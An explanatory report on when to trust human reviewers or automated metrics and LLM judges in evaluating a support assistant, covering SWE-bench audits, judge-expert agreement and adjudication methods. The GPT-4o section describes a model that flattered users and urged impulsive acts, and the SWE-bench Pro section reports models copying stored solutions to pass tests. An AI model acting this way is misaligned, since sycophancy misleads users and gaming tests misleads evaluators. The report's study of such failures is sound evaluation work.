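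Reviewers of the support assistant mostly need expertise in the shop's rules. A fluent writer who has never read the warranty terms lacks that expertise, much like the crowd workers who judged translations.

### Hiding the automated score

The simplest remedy for automation bias is a blind first review, as in Luo and Gao's audits. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which deciding first reduced over-reliance. But the physicians in Chanda's study also answered first, and many still gave up correct answers afterwards. So the team should save the first verdict and use it to estimate the error rate and test the judge. Any later change of mind can go in a separate field.

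Reviewers who never see the judge's score lose a chance to correct their own, because the judge sometimes detects what they missed. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos on a five-point scale, first alone and then with an LLM judge's scores and reasons. Their average error fell from 0.87 points to 0.73. Some of that gain may be artificial, since the researcher who set the reference scores had also read the judge's comments.

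Dong and colleagues altered some of the judge's scores by at least two points and told the experts only that the judge could be wrong. The experts then rated how much they agreed with each score. Their ratings separated altered scores from unaltered ones with an AUC of 0.77, meaning that a randomly chosen altered score would get a lower rating than a randomly chosen unaltered one about 77% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, so the experts were using the judge critically but were far from catching every altered score.

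Where reviewers have to see the AI's answer, a warning can help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That 50% error rate is much higher than that of most deployed systems. One group also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group's reasoning scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, the traffic light is also an automated verdict, and it will show green if the other models make the same mistake.

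Another option is to make checking easier. *Trusting the Tool* notes that explanations can make over-reliance worse, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A support reviewer would probably get more help from seeing the payment record next to a refund message than from reading an explanation of why the judge accepted the message.

### Planting faults

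A support team can measure its reviewers' miss rate by planting known faults in the queue, as the Welsh laboratories did to test their smear reviewers. Airports do this with Threat Image Projection, which adds images of fictitious weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Screeners find out immediately when they catch one, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard get more training.

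In the support example, suppose reviewers miss 15 of 50 planted faults, or 30%. If false alarms are negligible, dividing the observed 3.5% by 0.7 gives the true rate of 5%, but the correction is only as good as the estimate of the miss rate:

| Planted faults | Missed | 95% interval for the miss rate | Corrected error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 15 | 19% to 44% | 4.3% to 6.2% |
| 200 | 60 | 24% to 37% | 4.6% to 5.5% |

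The last column treats the 3.5% as exact. With 456 ordinary answers and 50 planted ones, the full margin of error is about ±2.6 points, compared with ±2 for reviewers who never miss anything. The planted answers must not count towards the error rate. They can accumulate over several months if the reviewers and the kinds of fault stay much the same.

Planted faults are useful only if they resemble real ones. Dong and colleagues discarded eight of their 34 altered scores because they kept only errors that experts agreed on and could verify from the video. This makes the test cleaner, but real faults include debatable and hard-to-check ones, so a miss rate based on obvious planted faults is probably too low. Confirmed faults from earlier months, with the names and order numbers changed, are better than invented ones.

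Planted errors can also make reviewers more alert. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. For half of the students, one block also included 50 extra displays that all contained a T, followed by feedback. This raised the share of displays with a T to 25%, and these students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms. Later experiments by the same team suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that it mostly applied to the kind of target that had been planted. Planting wrong warranty terms may therefore do little to help reviewers spot false refund messages.

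If planted faults keep reviewers alert, the miss rate measured with them will be lower than the rate in weeks without them. A team can plant faults in every batch, so that the measured rate always applies, or add them as sparingly as Evans and colleagues did.

Epping and colleagues tested the idea on a working labelling platform with 290 crowd workers. A third of the images workers saw had known answers and came with feedback. Cancerous cells appeared in 20% of the other images and in either 20% or 50% of the feedback images. Workers who got the 50% mix missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

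The largest improvement came from asking workers how likely each cell was to be cancerous, then using the known images to correct their estimates. With the 20% mix, a simple yes-or-no vote among nine workers missed about 28% of cancerous cells. The corrected average of nine estimates missed about 9%, with false alarms on about 3% of healthy cells. In one example without the final correction, about three-quarters of the images that the crowd rated 29% to 43% likely to be cancerous were cancerous. The workers had noticed signs of cancer but underestimated its likelihood. Support reviewers could likewise estimate the probability that each answer is faulty, and the team could use planted faults and known good answers to choose the probability above which an answer counts as faulty.

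### A second reader and shorter sessions

What a second reader adds depends on how the team combines the verdicts. If each reviewer misses 30% of faults and wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, and their mistakes are independent, the results are:

| Rule for calling an answer faulty | Faults missed | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer says so | 30% | 1% |
| Either of two says so | 9% | 2% |
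| At least two of three say so | 22% | 0.03% |
| Both of two say so | 51% | 0.01% |

The main weakness of adding a second reviewer is that both may make the same mistakes. *Errors in visual search* found that misses of clearly visible targets were almost entirely random, so a second look helps most there. When targets were harder to see, more of the misses were systematic, and a second person may well miss those too.

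Evidence from search tasks is mixed on whether a second reader helps. Becker and colleagues cite one study in which double reading reduced the low-prevalence effect and one in which it did not. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve detection over double screening. Majority voting can make detection worse. When each student in Epping's analysis missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells, a vote among seven missed slightly more, because most voters were usually wrong. A team that wants to catch costly faults should therefore act when either reader objects. Because a second reading doubles the cost, the team should save it for answers about matters such as large refunds.

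The case for limiting workload is more indirect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and found that people missed the rare ones mainly when their attention had drifted. Making people go slower doesn't solve this. Wolfe and colleagues tried that and six other measures, and only bursts of common targets with feedback improved the detection of rare ones, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. False alarms also rose in that experiment, unlike in Becker's.

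Breaks and short sessions are a sensible precaution, but these experiments don't show how many answers a person can review before attention fades. Nobody tested the Brazilian smear reviewers' limit of 40 a day against a higher one. A support team can look for its own limit by comparing the share of planted faults that reviewers miss in the first and second halves of a session. If the miss rate rises from 20% to 40%, the team needs about 80 planted faults in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the change.

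## When people and automated metrics disagree, which has been right?

Automated metrics have been wrong in both directions. Software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that passed a well-known set of tests. But engineers who examined the tasks in that set that an AI model often failed found that 59% had faulty tests or descriptions. People have been inconsistent too. The same maintainers rejected nearly a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted.

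Nobody drew these cases at random from all disagreements, so they show how metrics and people fail but not how often each is right.

### Code that passed its tests

METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared automated tests of AI-written code with human review. In its *Research Update* (2025), an AI agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours each. METR then ran the tests that the developers had written for their own solutions. The agent could not see these tests, and its code passed them 38% of the time (±19 points).

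METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's solutions and judged that none could be added to the project without more work. Four of the 15 had passed every test. One of those four had a fault in its core function, which the tests should have caught. The tests did not cover the other problems. All four solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three broke formatting rules and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each one.

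Four solutions is a small sample. Even if half of all test-passing solutions were fit to merge, there would be a 6% chance of finding none in four. METR's staff also do not decide what goes into these projects.

METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) dealt with both weaknesses. Four active maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 repairs to open-source Python projects. METR did not tell them who wrote each solution, and it mixed in 47 human-written ones that the projects had merged.

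The maintainers accepted only 68% of those 47, so METR used that figure as the standard for the AI. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%. After this adjustment, models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points before it, and roughly half of the solutions that passed the tests still fell short. The 68% figure is imprecise because it comes from only 47 solutions, and its 95% interval runs from about 54% to 80%.

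The maintainers' reasons for rejecting solutions matter as much as how many they rejected. Some solutions did not fix the problem or broke other code, and in those cases the tests were wrong. Others worked but were verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, which the tests did not measure. The improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was mostly in code quality, so the test scores would have shown little of it.

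The agents had a single attempt, which put them at a disadvantage because human developers usually revise their work after feedback. But METR also asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, so the figure of one half may not hold for current models.

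A support assistant's reply may likewise pass every rule check and still be one that no supervisor would send.

### The ChatGPT update that felt off

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the update went through. Results on the company's offline tests generally looked good. In an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares the results, users seemed to like it. But some expert testers who talked to the model reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

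OpenAI released the update because of positive signals from users. Within two days it was clear that the model flattered people, validated their doubts and anger, and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday.

No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes as a new training signal, so users' preference for agreeable answers probably contributed to both the fault and the good trial results that hid it. Customers would likewise give high ratings to a support assistant that promised everyone a refund.

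Accounts differ on how specific the testers' warning was. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up an internal channel to discuss sycophancy. If so, the experts had identified the fault before release.

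The testers were right about this update, but one case can't show how reliable such hunches are. If every update felt off to testers, their unease about this one would carry no information. OpenAI's checks had also let an earlier sycophantic version through. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version the company restored was one of those its chief executive, Sam Altman, called too sycophantic.

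OpenAI has since committed to blocking a release over behaviour problems on the strength of qualitative evidence, even when the A/B tests look good.

### Tests that failed correct code

SWE-bench Verified, whose tests were too kind in METR's study, has also rejected correct code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82:

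- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses another name fails.
- In 26 tasks, the tests covered features that the description left out. One description asks for a single repair to a mathematical function, but the tests check three.
- The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

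The 82 faulty tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark. That is a minimum, because OpenAI did not audit the tasks that o3 solved reliably. Tasks whose tests accept bad code would mostly be among those.

When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experts reviewed each candidate task to remove unfair tests, yet these 82 tasks remained. The later reviewers had the advantage of knowing which tasks a capable model kept failing.

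METR's maintainers found much less unfairness. They reviewed 31 solutions to 27 tasks, all rejected by the tests, and found valid solutions to only one of the tasks. With so few tasks, the true share could be as high as 18%, still far below 59%. The remaining gap probably comes from what each group examined. METR did not select tasks that a strong model kept failing, and its maintainers judged whole solutions, so a solution that failed an unfair test could still deserve rejection for another reason.

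Unfair tests can also favor a model that remembers the original repair over one that solves the problem from the description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning included details from the software's release notes about a parameter that the tests required but the description did not.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken. Five engineers per task, who formed their own view before seeing the automated analysis, found 249 broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one task whose instructions specify one space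 but whose hidden test requires two.

The engineers reported tests that let incomplete work through in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. By then the best models were passing 80.3% of tasks, so they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Lax tests explain some of those passes. Copying may explain others, since The Decoder reports that some models took solutions from a project's stored history.

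### How closely judges match experts

Few disagreements about support answers will get an audit like these, but a team can still measure how often its judge agrees with an expert and compare that with how often two experts agree with each other. Three recent benchmarks allow this comparison.

In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared AI-written work with a human expert's work on tasks from 44 occupations, without being told which was which. HealthBench, also from OpenAI, includes 29,511 cases in which two to five physicians judged whether an answer about health met a given criterion. Its original grader was GPT-4.1, and *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer model, Gemma 4 31B, as a grader against the same physicians' judgements. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts graded six models' answers to 413 management questions, with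 two experts for each answer.

| Benchmark | Judge | Measure | Judge with expert | Expert with expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Agreement | 65.7% | 70.8% |
| HealthBench | Gemma 4 31B | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |
| EuroExec, order of preference | DeepSeek v4-Pro | Kendall's τ | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| EuroExec, checklist | DeepSeek v4-Pro | Kendall's τ | 0.51 | 0.43 |

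In GDPval, two graders get full credit for the same verdict and half credit if only one calls a tie, so flipping a coin would score 50%. Measured above that baseline, the automated judge agreed with experts about three-quarters as much as the experts agreed with each other. It did worse on the work of strong OpenAI models, perhaps because models tend to favour output like their own. Patwardhan and colleagues tested only this judge, which newer models have since surpassed, and they still recommend human grading.

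Macro F1 averages a judge's accuracy on met and unmet criteria so that the more common verdict doesn't dominate. Gemma matched individual physicians slightly better on this measure than they matched each other. But its scores for one model differed from those OpenAI published using the original grader. They were 6.9 points higher on the full benchmark, 11.6 higher on the hard questions and 6.4 lower on the criteria that physicians had agreed on. So a judge can match physicians as well as they match each other and still produce scores that aren't comparable with another judge's.

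Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two graders put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Without ties, two experts with a τ of 0.34 order 67% of pairs the same way, and the judge and an expert, with a τ of 0.47, do so for about 74%.

Arnal and colleagues argue that this apparent win for the judge is an artefact of the judge exaggerating the differences between models. On a five-point scale, the experts' average scores ran from 3.04 for the weakest model to 4.14 for the strongest, and the judge's from 2.72 to 4.54. Exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, because τ depends only on the order of the answers. A judge that consistently gave higher scores to the stronger models' answers would match many of the experts' orderings, even if it missed what was wrong with a particular answer.

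The judge ranked all six models in the same order as the experts, so it would have worked for choosing between them. It was less suitable for deciding whether an answer was good enough, because it gave every model a lower checklist score than the experts did, by up to 10.6 points. The study used only one judge, DeepSeek v4-Pro.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing averages leaves open whether a judge is close enough to people to take over their work. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a statistical test for deciding this. It asks whether the judge matches a group of human graders at least as well as one of the group's own members does, with some allowance for the judge's lower cost. The steps are:

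1. At least three people and the judge grade a random set of outputs, usually 50 to 100.
2. Set one person aside. For each output, measure how well that person's grade matches the grades of the others, and how well the judge's does.
3. Record d = 1 if the person matches the others better, −1 if the judge does, and 0 for a tie.
4. Choose an allowance ε for the judge's lower cost, and test whether the average of d is significantly below ε.
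5. Repeat for each person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

For n outputs, the test statistic in step 4 is

t = (average of d − ε) / (s / √n)

where s is the standard deviation of d. Suppose three support reviewers and the judge grade 100 answers. With the third reviewer set aside, the judge ties on 84 answers, does better on six and does worse on ten. The average of d is 0.04 and s is 0.4. If ε is 0.2, t is −4, and the judge wins easily. If ε is 0.1, t is −1.5, and it does not.

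The result can therefore depend on the choice of ε. Calderon and colleagues use 0.2 when the judge would replace experts, 0.15 for trained graders and 0.1 for crowd workers, because experts cost more. This gives the judge the largest allowance when it would replace the most qualified people.

Rare faults cause a bigger problem for a support team. If five of the 100 answers are faulty and all three reviewers grade perfectly, a program that accepts every answer ties with them on 95 and loses on five, so it passes the test even with ε at 0.1. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which the team would need.

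They applied the basic test to six models from 2024 on ten datasets. These are the results when the prompt contained no worked examples:

| What the graders assessed | Human graders | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Star ratings implied by restaurant reviews | Crowd workers | 6 of 6 |
| Sentiment about aspects of restaurants | Crowd workers | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate articles | Trained | 5 of 6 |
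| Features of skin lesions in photographs | Trained | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | Trained | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | Experts | 2 of 6 |
| Relationship between two words | Crowd workers | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | Crowd workers | 1 of 4 |
| Quality of summaries | Experts | 0 of 6 |
| Which of two chatbot conversations is better | Experts | 0 of 6 |

Models passed in 25 of the 56 combinations. Adding four graded examples to the prompt helped most judges. Two judges then passed on summaries, but none passed on chatbot conversations. Results also varied within a dataset. All the models passed on the colours of skin lesions but struggled with their shape and borders. In the emotional support dataset, all the models passed on sensitivity, and all failed on four of the ten aspects, often those that needed more emotional intelligence or a better grasp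 of context.

*AltRA-Test* (2026), a later version, does not require the same people to grade every output. It repeatedly draws a few human grades for each output, replaces one with the judge's grade, and checks whether agreement within the group drops by more than a set amount. About 100 outputs are often enough. Language models again passed in about half of the setups, and whether they passed depended mainly on the task.

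Both tests measure agreement with a group, not correctness. Calderon and colleagues prove that when grades are categories, the ideal judge for their test always gives the majority's verdict. The test therefore penalises a judge for finding a fault that the majority missed.

### Which faults favour the metric, and which favour people

Metrics do best when the rule is explicit and the metric has the facts it needs. A program is better suited than a person to checking whether code runs or a refund stays within its limit, because fatigue doesn't affect its results over hundreds of cases. LLM judges also did well on simple classification, such as inferring a star rating from a review.

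Access to the facts can matter more than the quality of the judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an assistant that received three passages about building costs and replied that they did not give the cost of adding a second floor. In three runs, a judge that saw only the reply found nothing wrong. When it also saw the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a price per square foot.

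On a larger dataset, three judges whose prices differed by a factor of 10 to 17 had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.565 to 0.587 without the source material and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Guessing would score 0.5. In another experiment, the most relevant 11% of the source was almost as useful as all of it. The support assistant's team should therefore give the judge the relevant warranty clause before paying for a better judge.

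People are better at catching faults that nobody has written a rule for. OpenAI's testers sensed a change in the model's manner that no test measured, and METR's maintainers objected to code that worked but would have been hard to maintain. People also do better when a correct answer can take many forms. An engineer can see that a function with an unexpected name does the job, even if a test that checks for one name rejects it. But people miss faults when they look at the wrong thing, as happened when three experts approved each faulty SWE-bench task.

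When experts often disagree with each other, as in GDPval and EuroExec, a single expert's verdict is weak evidence that the automated judge is wrong. Some of these disagreements are about taste or standards and have no right answer.

Even when there is a right answer and the reviewer is more accurate overall, the judge wins many disagreements. Take the imaginary judge from earlier, which accepts 98% of good answers and rejects 60% of faulty ones. Compare it with a reviewer who misses 30% of faults and wrongly rejects 1% of good answers. If 5% of answers are faulty and the two make mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 5,100 of the month's 100,000 answers:

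| | Disagreements | Judge right | Reviewer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge rejects, reviewer accepts | 2,781 | 900 (32%) | 1,881 (68%) |
| Judge accepts, reviewer rejects | 2,331 | 931 (40%) | 1,400 (60%) |

The reviewer is right in 64% of these cases, but a team that always sided with the reviewer would dismiss 900 real faults that the judge had found. How often the reviewer is right also depends on the metric. If a rule check compares each refund message with the payment record and almost never makes a mistake, it will be right in nearly every disagreement about whether the refund went through.

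## How should a disagreement be settled?

When a metric and a reviewer disagree, a team should first find out why, because the cause determines who can settle the disagreement and what needs fixing. Adjudication, the procedure that produces the final verdict, can correct the labels on disputed outputs, but not on outputs where the metric and the reviewer agree and are both wrong. A team that re-examines only the disputes will therefore usually overestimate its metric's accuracy.

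### Finding the cause

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant about some opened headphones, and it replies, "You can return them within 30 days for a full refund." The LLM judge accepts the answer and a reviewer rejects it. There are four likely causes:

| Cause | What happened | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's slip | The reviewer misread the order date and thought the 30 days had passed | Correct the verdict and count it as a false alarm by the reviewer |
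| Fault in the metric | The judge had the returns policy but overlooked its exception for opened headphones | Repair the judge and rescore every answer about opened goods |
| Ambiguous criterion | The rubric asks for a "complete" answer, and the reviewer thinks this includes how long a refund takes | Rewrite the criterion and regrade the answers it affects |
| Missing information | The order record, which only the reviewer could see, shows a final-sale item | Give the judge the order record and run it again |

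Asking more people to vote works well when the disagreement comes from a slip, such as a misread date, since a second reader is unlikely to make the same mistake. It could make things worse when reviewers lack information. If two extra reviewers saw only the conversation, they might outvote the one person who had seen the order.

The remedies also differ in how many outputs they affect. The reviewer's slip affected one verdict, but the judge may have made the same mistake on hundreds of answers about opened goods. Correcting only the disputed score would leave the others wrong.

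Medical laboratories sort conflicts in a similar way. In *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, software and technologists read culture plates on which colonies of a drug-resistant bacterium appear in colour. When they disagreed, a supervisor or laboratory director looked at the image again and assigned one of three causes: residue from the sample had coloured the plate, the colony's colour was borderline, or the technologist had missed a colony. These correspond to a fault in the metric, an ambiguous criterion and a slip. The laboratories could not look for missing information, because the specimens were no longer available for further tests.

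### Who gets the final word

One common procedure is to bring in another reader when two scores differ by more than a set amount. ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, has used this procedure with a scoring program called e-rater. As Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues (2014) describe it, one person scores the essay, and e-rater also scores it as a check. If the two scores are close, the person's score stands. Otherwise, a second person scores the essay, and the final score is the average of the two human scores.

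The test-preparation company PowerScore dates this use of e-rater to 2008 and puts the threshold at half a point on a scale of 0 to 6. If a reader gives an essay a 4 and e-rater gives it a 3.7, the score is 4. If e-rater gives it a 3.2, a second person reads it. If that person gives it a 3, the final score is 3.5. In 2011, ETS described a wider threshold for two human readers, with a third reader settling any difference of more than one point (quoted in a forum post by dntw8up, 2011).

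The e-rater rule allows for mistakes by either the first reader or the software. In an account of the original proposal, ETS explains that the second reader checks whether a factor such as fatigue affected the first reader's score, or whether features of the essay distorted the software's score. Because e-rater's score never counts, a faulty program mainly creates extra reading. For *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (2014), researchers deliberately biased the program, as if they had trained it on weaker test takers, and the need for adjudication rose by 5% to 8%.

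A later version of the rule gives the software more influence. According to PrepScholar's *How Is the GRE Essay Scored?*, the score is the average of the human and computer scores when they closely agree. When they don't, a second person's score still replaces the computer's.

In Network for Public Education's *The Fraud of Computer Scoring on the Common Core Exams*, Les Perelman, a retired director of a writing program at MIT, objects that reports on automated scoring leave out the most important results, which are how often adjudication finds the machine right, the human right, or both wrong. A support team should record all three. A machine can still add a lot of accuracy when the human is usually right, though Perelman argues that it adds little. The reviewer is right in 64% of disputes with the imaginary judge described earlier, yet the judge finds 900 faults a month that the reviewer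 would have accepted.

Yes-or-no verdicts can't differ by degree, so every conflict needs a decision. Three reviewers can vote on every answer, or two can read it and call a third only when they disagree. Both methods give the same verdicts, because a third vote can't change the result when the first two match. The second method takes about a third less reading.

A team can instead give one expert the final say on quality standards, though the expert can take advice. hamel.dev's *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025) recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies and calls the expert a "benevolent dictator". For a support assistant, the expert might be the director of customer service. The guide suggests that companies working in several fields or cultures use several graders and measure their agreement.

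This is practical advice rather than a research finding. Following it gets decisions made and makes the labels more consistent, but the expert's mistakes become the standard everyone else has to match. A simple check is to have the expert regrade 50 old answers without seeing the earlier verdicts.

Here is how the procedures compare on a random sample of 456 answers. Each ordinary reviewer misses 30% of faults and wrongly rejects 1% of good answers, the judge is the imaginary one from earlier, and all mistakes are independent:

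| Procedure | Human readings | Faults missed | Good answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 456 | 30% | 1% |
| Three reviewers vote | 1,368 | 22% | 0.03% |
| Two reviewers, with a third if they disagree | 930 | 22% | 0.03% |
| Judge and one reviewer, with an expert if they disagree | 479 | 12% | 0.02% |

The last row assumes an expert who is always right. If the expert misses 10% of the faults in dispute, the procedure misses about 17% overall, which is still fewer than the vote misses, and it takes about half as much reading as calling in a third reviewer. The procedure works well because the judge and the reviewer overlook different faults. If they tended to overlook the same ones, fewer faults would reach the expert.

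### When specialists talk it through

Discussion takes longer than a vote, but it can change the result. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) compared the two methods on photographs of the retina. Three retina specialists independently graded 1,813 images for damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale from none to most severe. They then discussed every image they had disagreed on until they reached a consensus.

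The consensus differed from the majority vote on 113 images, about 6% of the total. After discussion, the specialists raised the grade on 97 of these and lowered it on 16. They agreed that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. The majority vote had missed 25 of those 210 (11.9%), and individual specialists had missed between 18% and 26%.

Three other eye doctors also graded the images. Their majority vote differed from the specialists' consensus on 193, and a retina specialist assigned a likely cause to each:

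| Cause | Images |
|---|---|
| Missed a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) | 69 |
| Artifact, such as dust on the lens, or real damage? | 39 |
| Microaneurysm or bleeding? | 30 |
| How far the damage extends | 26 |
| Other | 29 |

Many of these errors are easy to correct once someone points them out. A grader who has overlooked a tiny bulge can look again, and a specialist who has noticed that the same speck appears in many photographs can explain that it is dust. If three graders settle the disagreement by voting, that specialist's vote counts no more than the others, however good the explanation.

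Discussion also showed that the specialists had been using different rules. When grading swelling at the centre of the retina, some counted fatty deposits up to twice as far away as the standard protocol allows. A vote would have settled the grade for each image without revealing this. The official definitions of the grades also had gaps, and many disagreements ended once the three specialists agreed on more precise definitions.

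The choice of reference labels affected how good the AI looked. Krause and colleagues measured an older model and an improved one by AUC, where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.952 to 0.986 against the majority vote and from 0.942 to 0.986 against the consensus, so the same improvement looked about 30% larger against the consensus.

The researchers treated the consensus as correct, but they had no independent evidence, such as a later diagnosis, to confirm it. A persuasive specialist could have talked the other two out of a correct grade. The specialists also did not discuss the images they had all graded alike. If their misses were independent, all three would have missed only about 1% of the moderate or worse cases. The true share could be higher if specialists tend to miss the same faint damage.

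Krause and colleagues used discussion for the 3,737 images with which they tuned the model's settings, but not for the 1.6 million images that trained it, because discussion takes a lot of time. A support team could likewise save discussion for its calibration set and for disputes that raise a new question about the rubric.

### Why checking only the disputes flatters the metric

Suppose a metric and a reviewer both grade 1,000 outputs. They agree on 900, and an expert panel settles the other 100, siding with the metric on 60. The team adds the 900 to the 60 and reports that the metric is 96% accurate. But nobody has checked the 900:

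| | Outputs | Metric right |
|---|---|---|
| Agree, both right | 855 | 855 |
| Agree, both wrong | 45 | 0 |
| Disagree, panel sides with metric | 60 | 60 |
| Disagree, panel sides with reviewer | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 915 |

If the metric and the reviewer were both wrong on 45 of the outputs they agreed on, the metric's true accuracy is 91.5%. The reviewer's apparent accuracy is too high by the same amount, at 94% instead of 89.5%. The disputes correctly show that the metric was right more often than the reviewer, but they don't show how accurate either one is.

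In medical testing, this practice is called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) advises companies not to use it to calculate a test's performance. In its example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients, or 95.9%. A definitive test matches the new test for eight of the nine disputed patients, which raises the apparent agreement to 99.5%. But both tests are wrong about seven of the patients they agree on, so the new test is right for 212 patients, or 96.4%.

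The apparent figure cannot fall, because re-examination can turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse. FDA points out that even a coin flip would improve it. In the first example, flipping a coin for each of the 100 disputes would raise the metric's score from 90% to about 95% without adding any information about the outputs. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* finds that the bias is usually upward and its size depends on the accuracy of all three tests and the share of abnormal specimens.

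When faults are rare, this bias can have little effect on the judge's overall accuracy but a larger effect on the share of faulty answers it appears to catch. If the imaginary judge and an ordinary reviewer graded all 100,000 of the month's answers, they would both accept the same 600 or so faulty ones. Even a perfect expert who settled every dispute would not see those answers, so they would count as good. The judge's apparent accuracy would be 96.7%, close to the true 96.1%, but it would appear to catch 68% of faulty answers when it really catches 60%.

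Some developers of medical tests still report the improved agreement they get after retesting conflicting results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* describes further tests on 62 conflicting results, 34 of which remained unresolved, and reports that agreement on positive results improved to 95.3%. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* describes an investigation of conflicting results but does not use the findings to recalculate the test's performance.

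The remedy is to also adjudicate a random sample of the agreements. If the panel reads 100 of the 900 agreed outputs and finds that the metric and the reviewer were both wrong on five, the team can estimate that both were wrong on 45 of the 900. The metric's estimated accuracy is then 91.5%, with a margin of error of about ±3.6 points. Reading 300 agreed outputs would narrow the margin to about ±1.8 points.

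The panel can settle a disagreement only if it is more reliable than the two graders it is checking. It also shouldn't know which outputs were disputed. If it reads only disputed outputs, it knows that one of the graders objected to each one. Mixing in outputs the graders agreed on removes that clue.

Shared mistakes are harder to find when they are rare. Only about one in 155 of the answers that both the imaginary judge and the reviewer accept is faulty, so a panel that read 300 would expect to find about two. A sample of that size can rule out a very large problem but can't measure a small one. The team can read more of the riskier agreements, such as those where the judge had low confidence, as long as it weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

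### Utah's second physician

Utah's prescription pilot shows how a second review of only some cases can raise the reported rate of agreement with an AI. The first physician agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew and asked for more information in the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one of the two approved the renewal in 97% of all cases.

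The account mentions a second review only for cases that the first physician had not approved. Out of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91, and the second approved about six of the other nine. If nobody reviewed those 91 again, the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it.

A rough calculation suggests what a full second review might have found. Assume that the two physicians are equally strict, so that each would approve 91 of the 100. The second approved six that the first had not, and would therefore have objected to about six that the first approved:

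| | Second physician approves | Second physician objects |
|---|---|---|
| First physician approves | 85 (estimated) | 6 (estimated) |
| First physician asks for more information | 6 | 3 |

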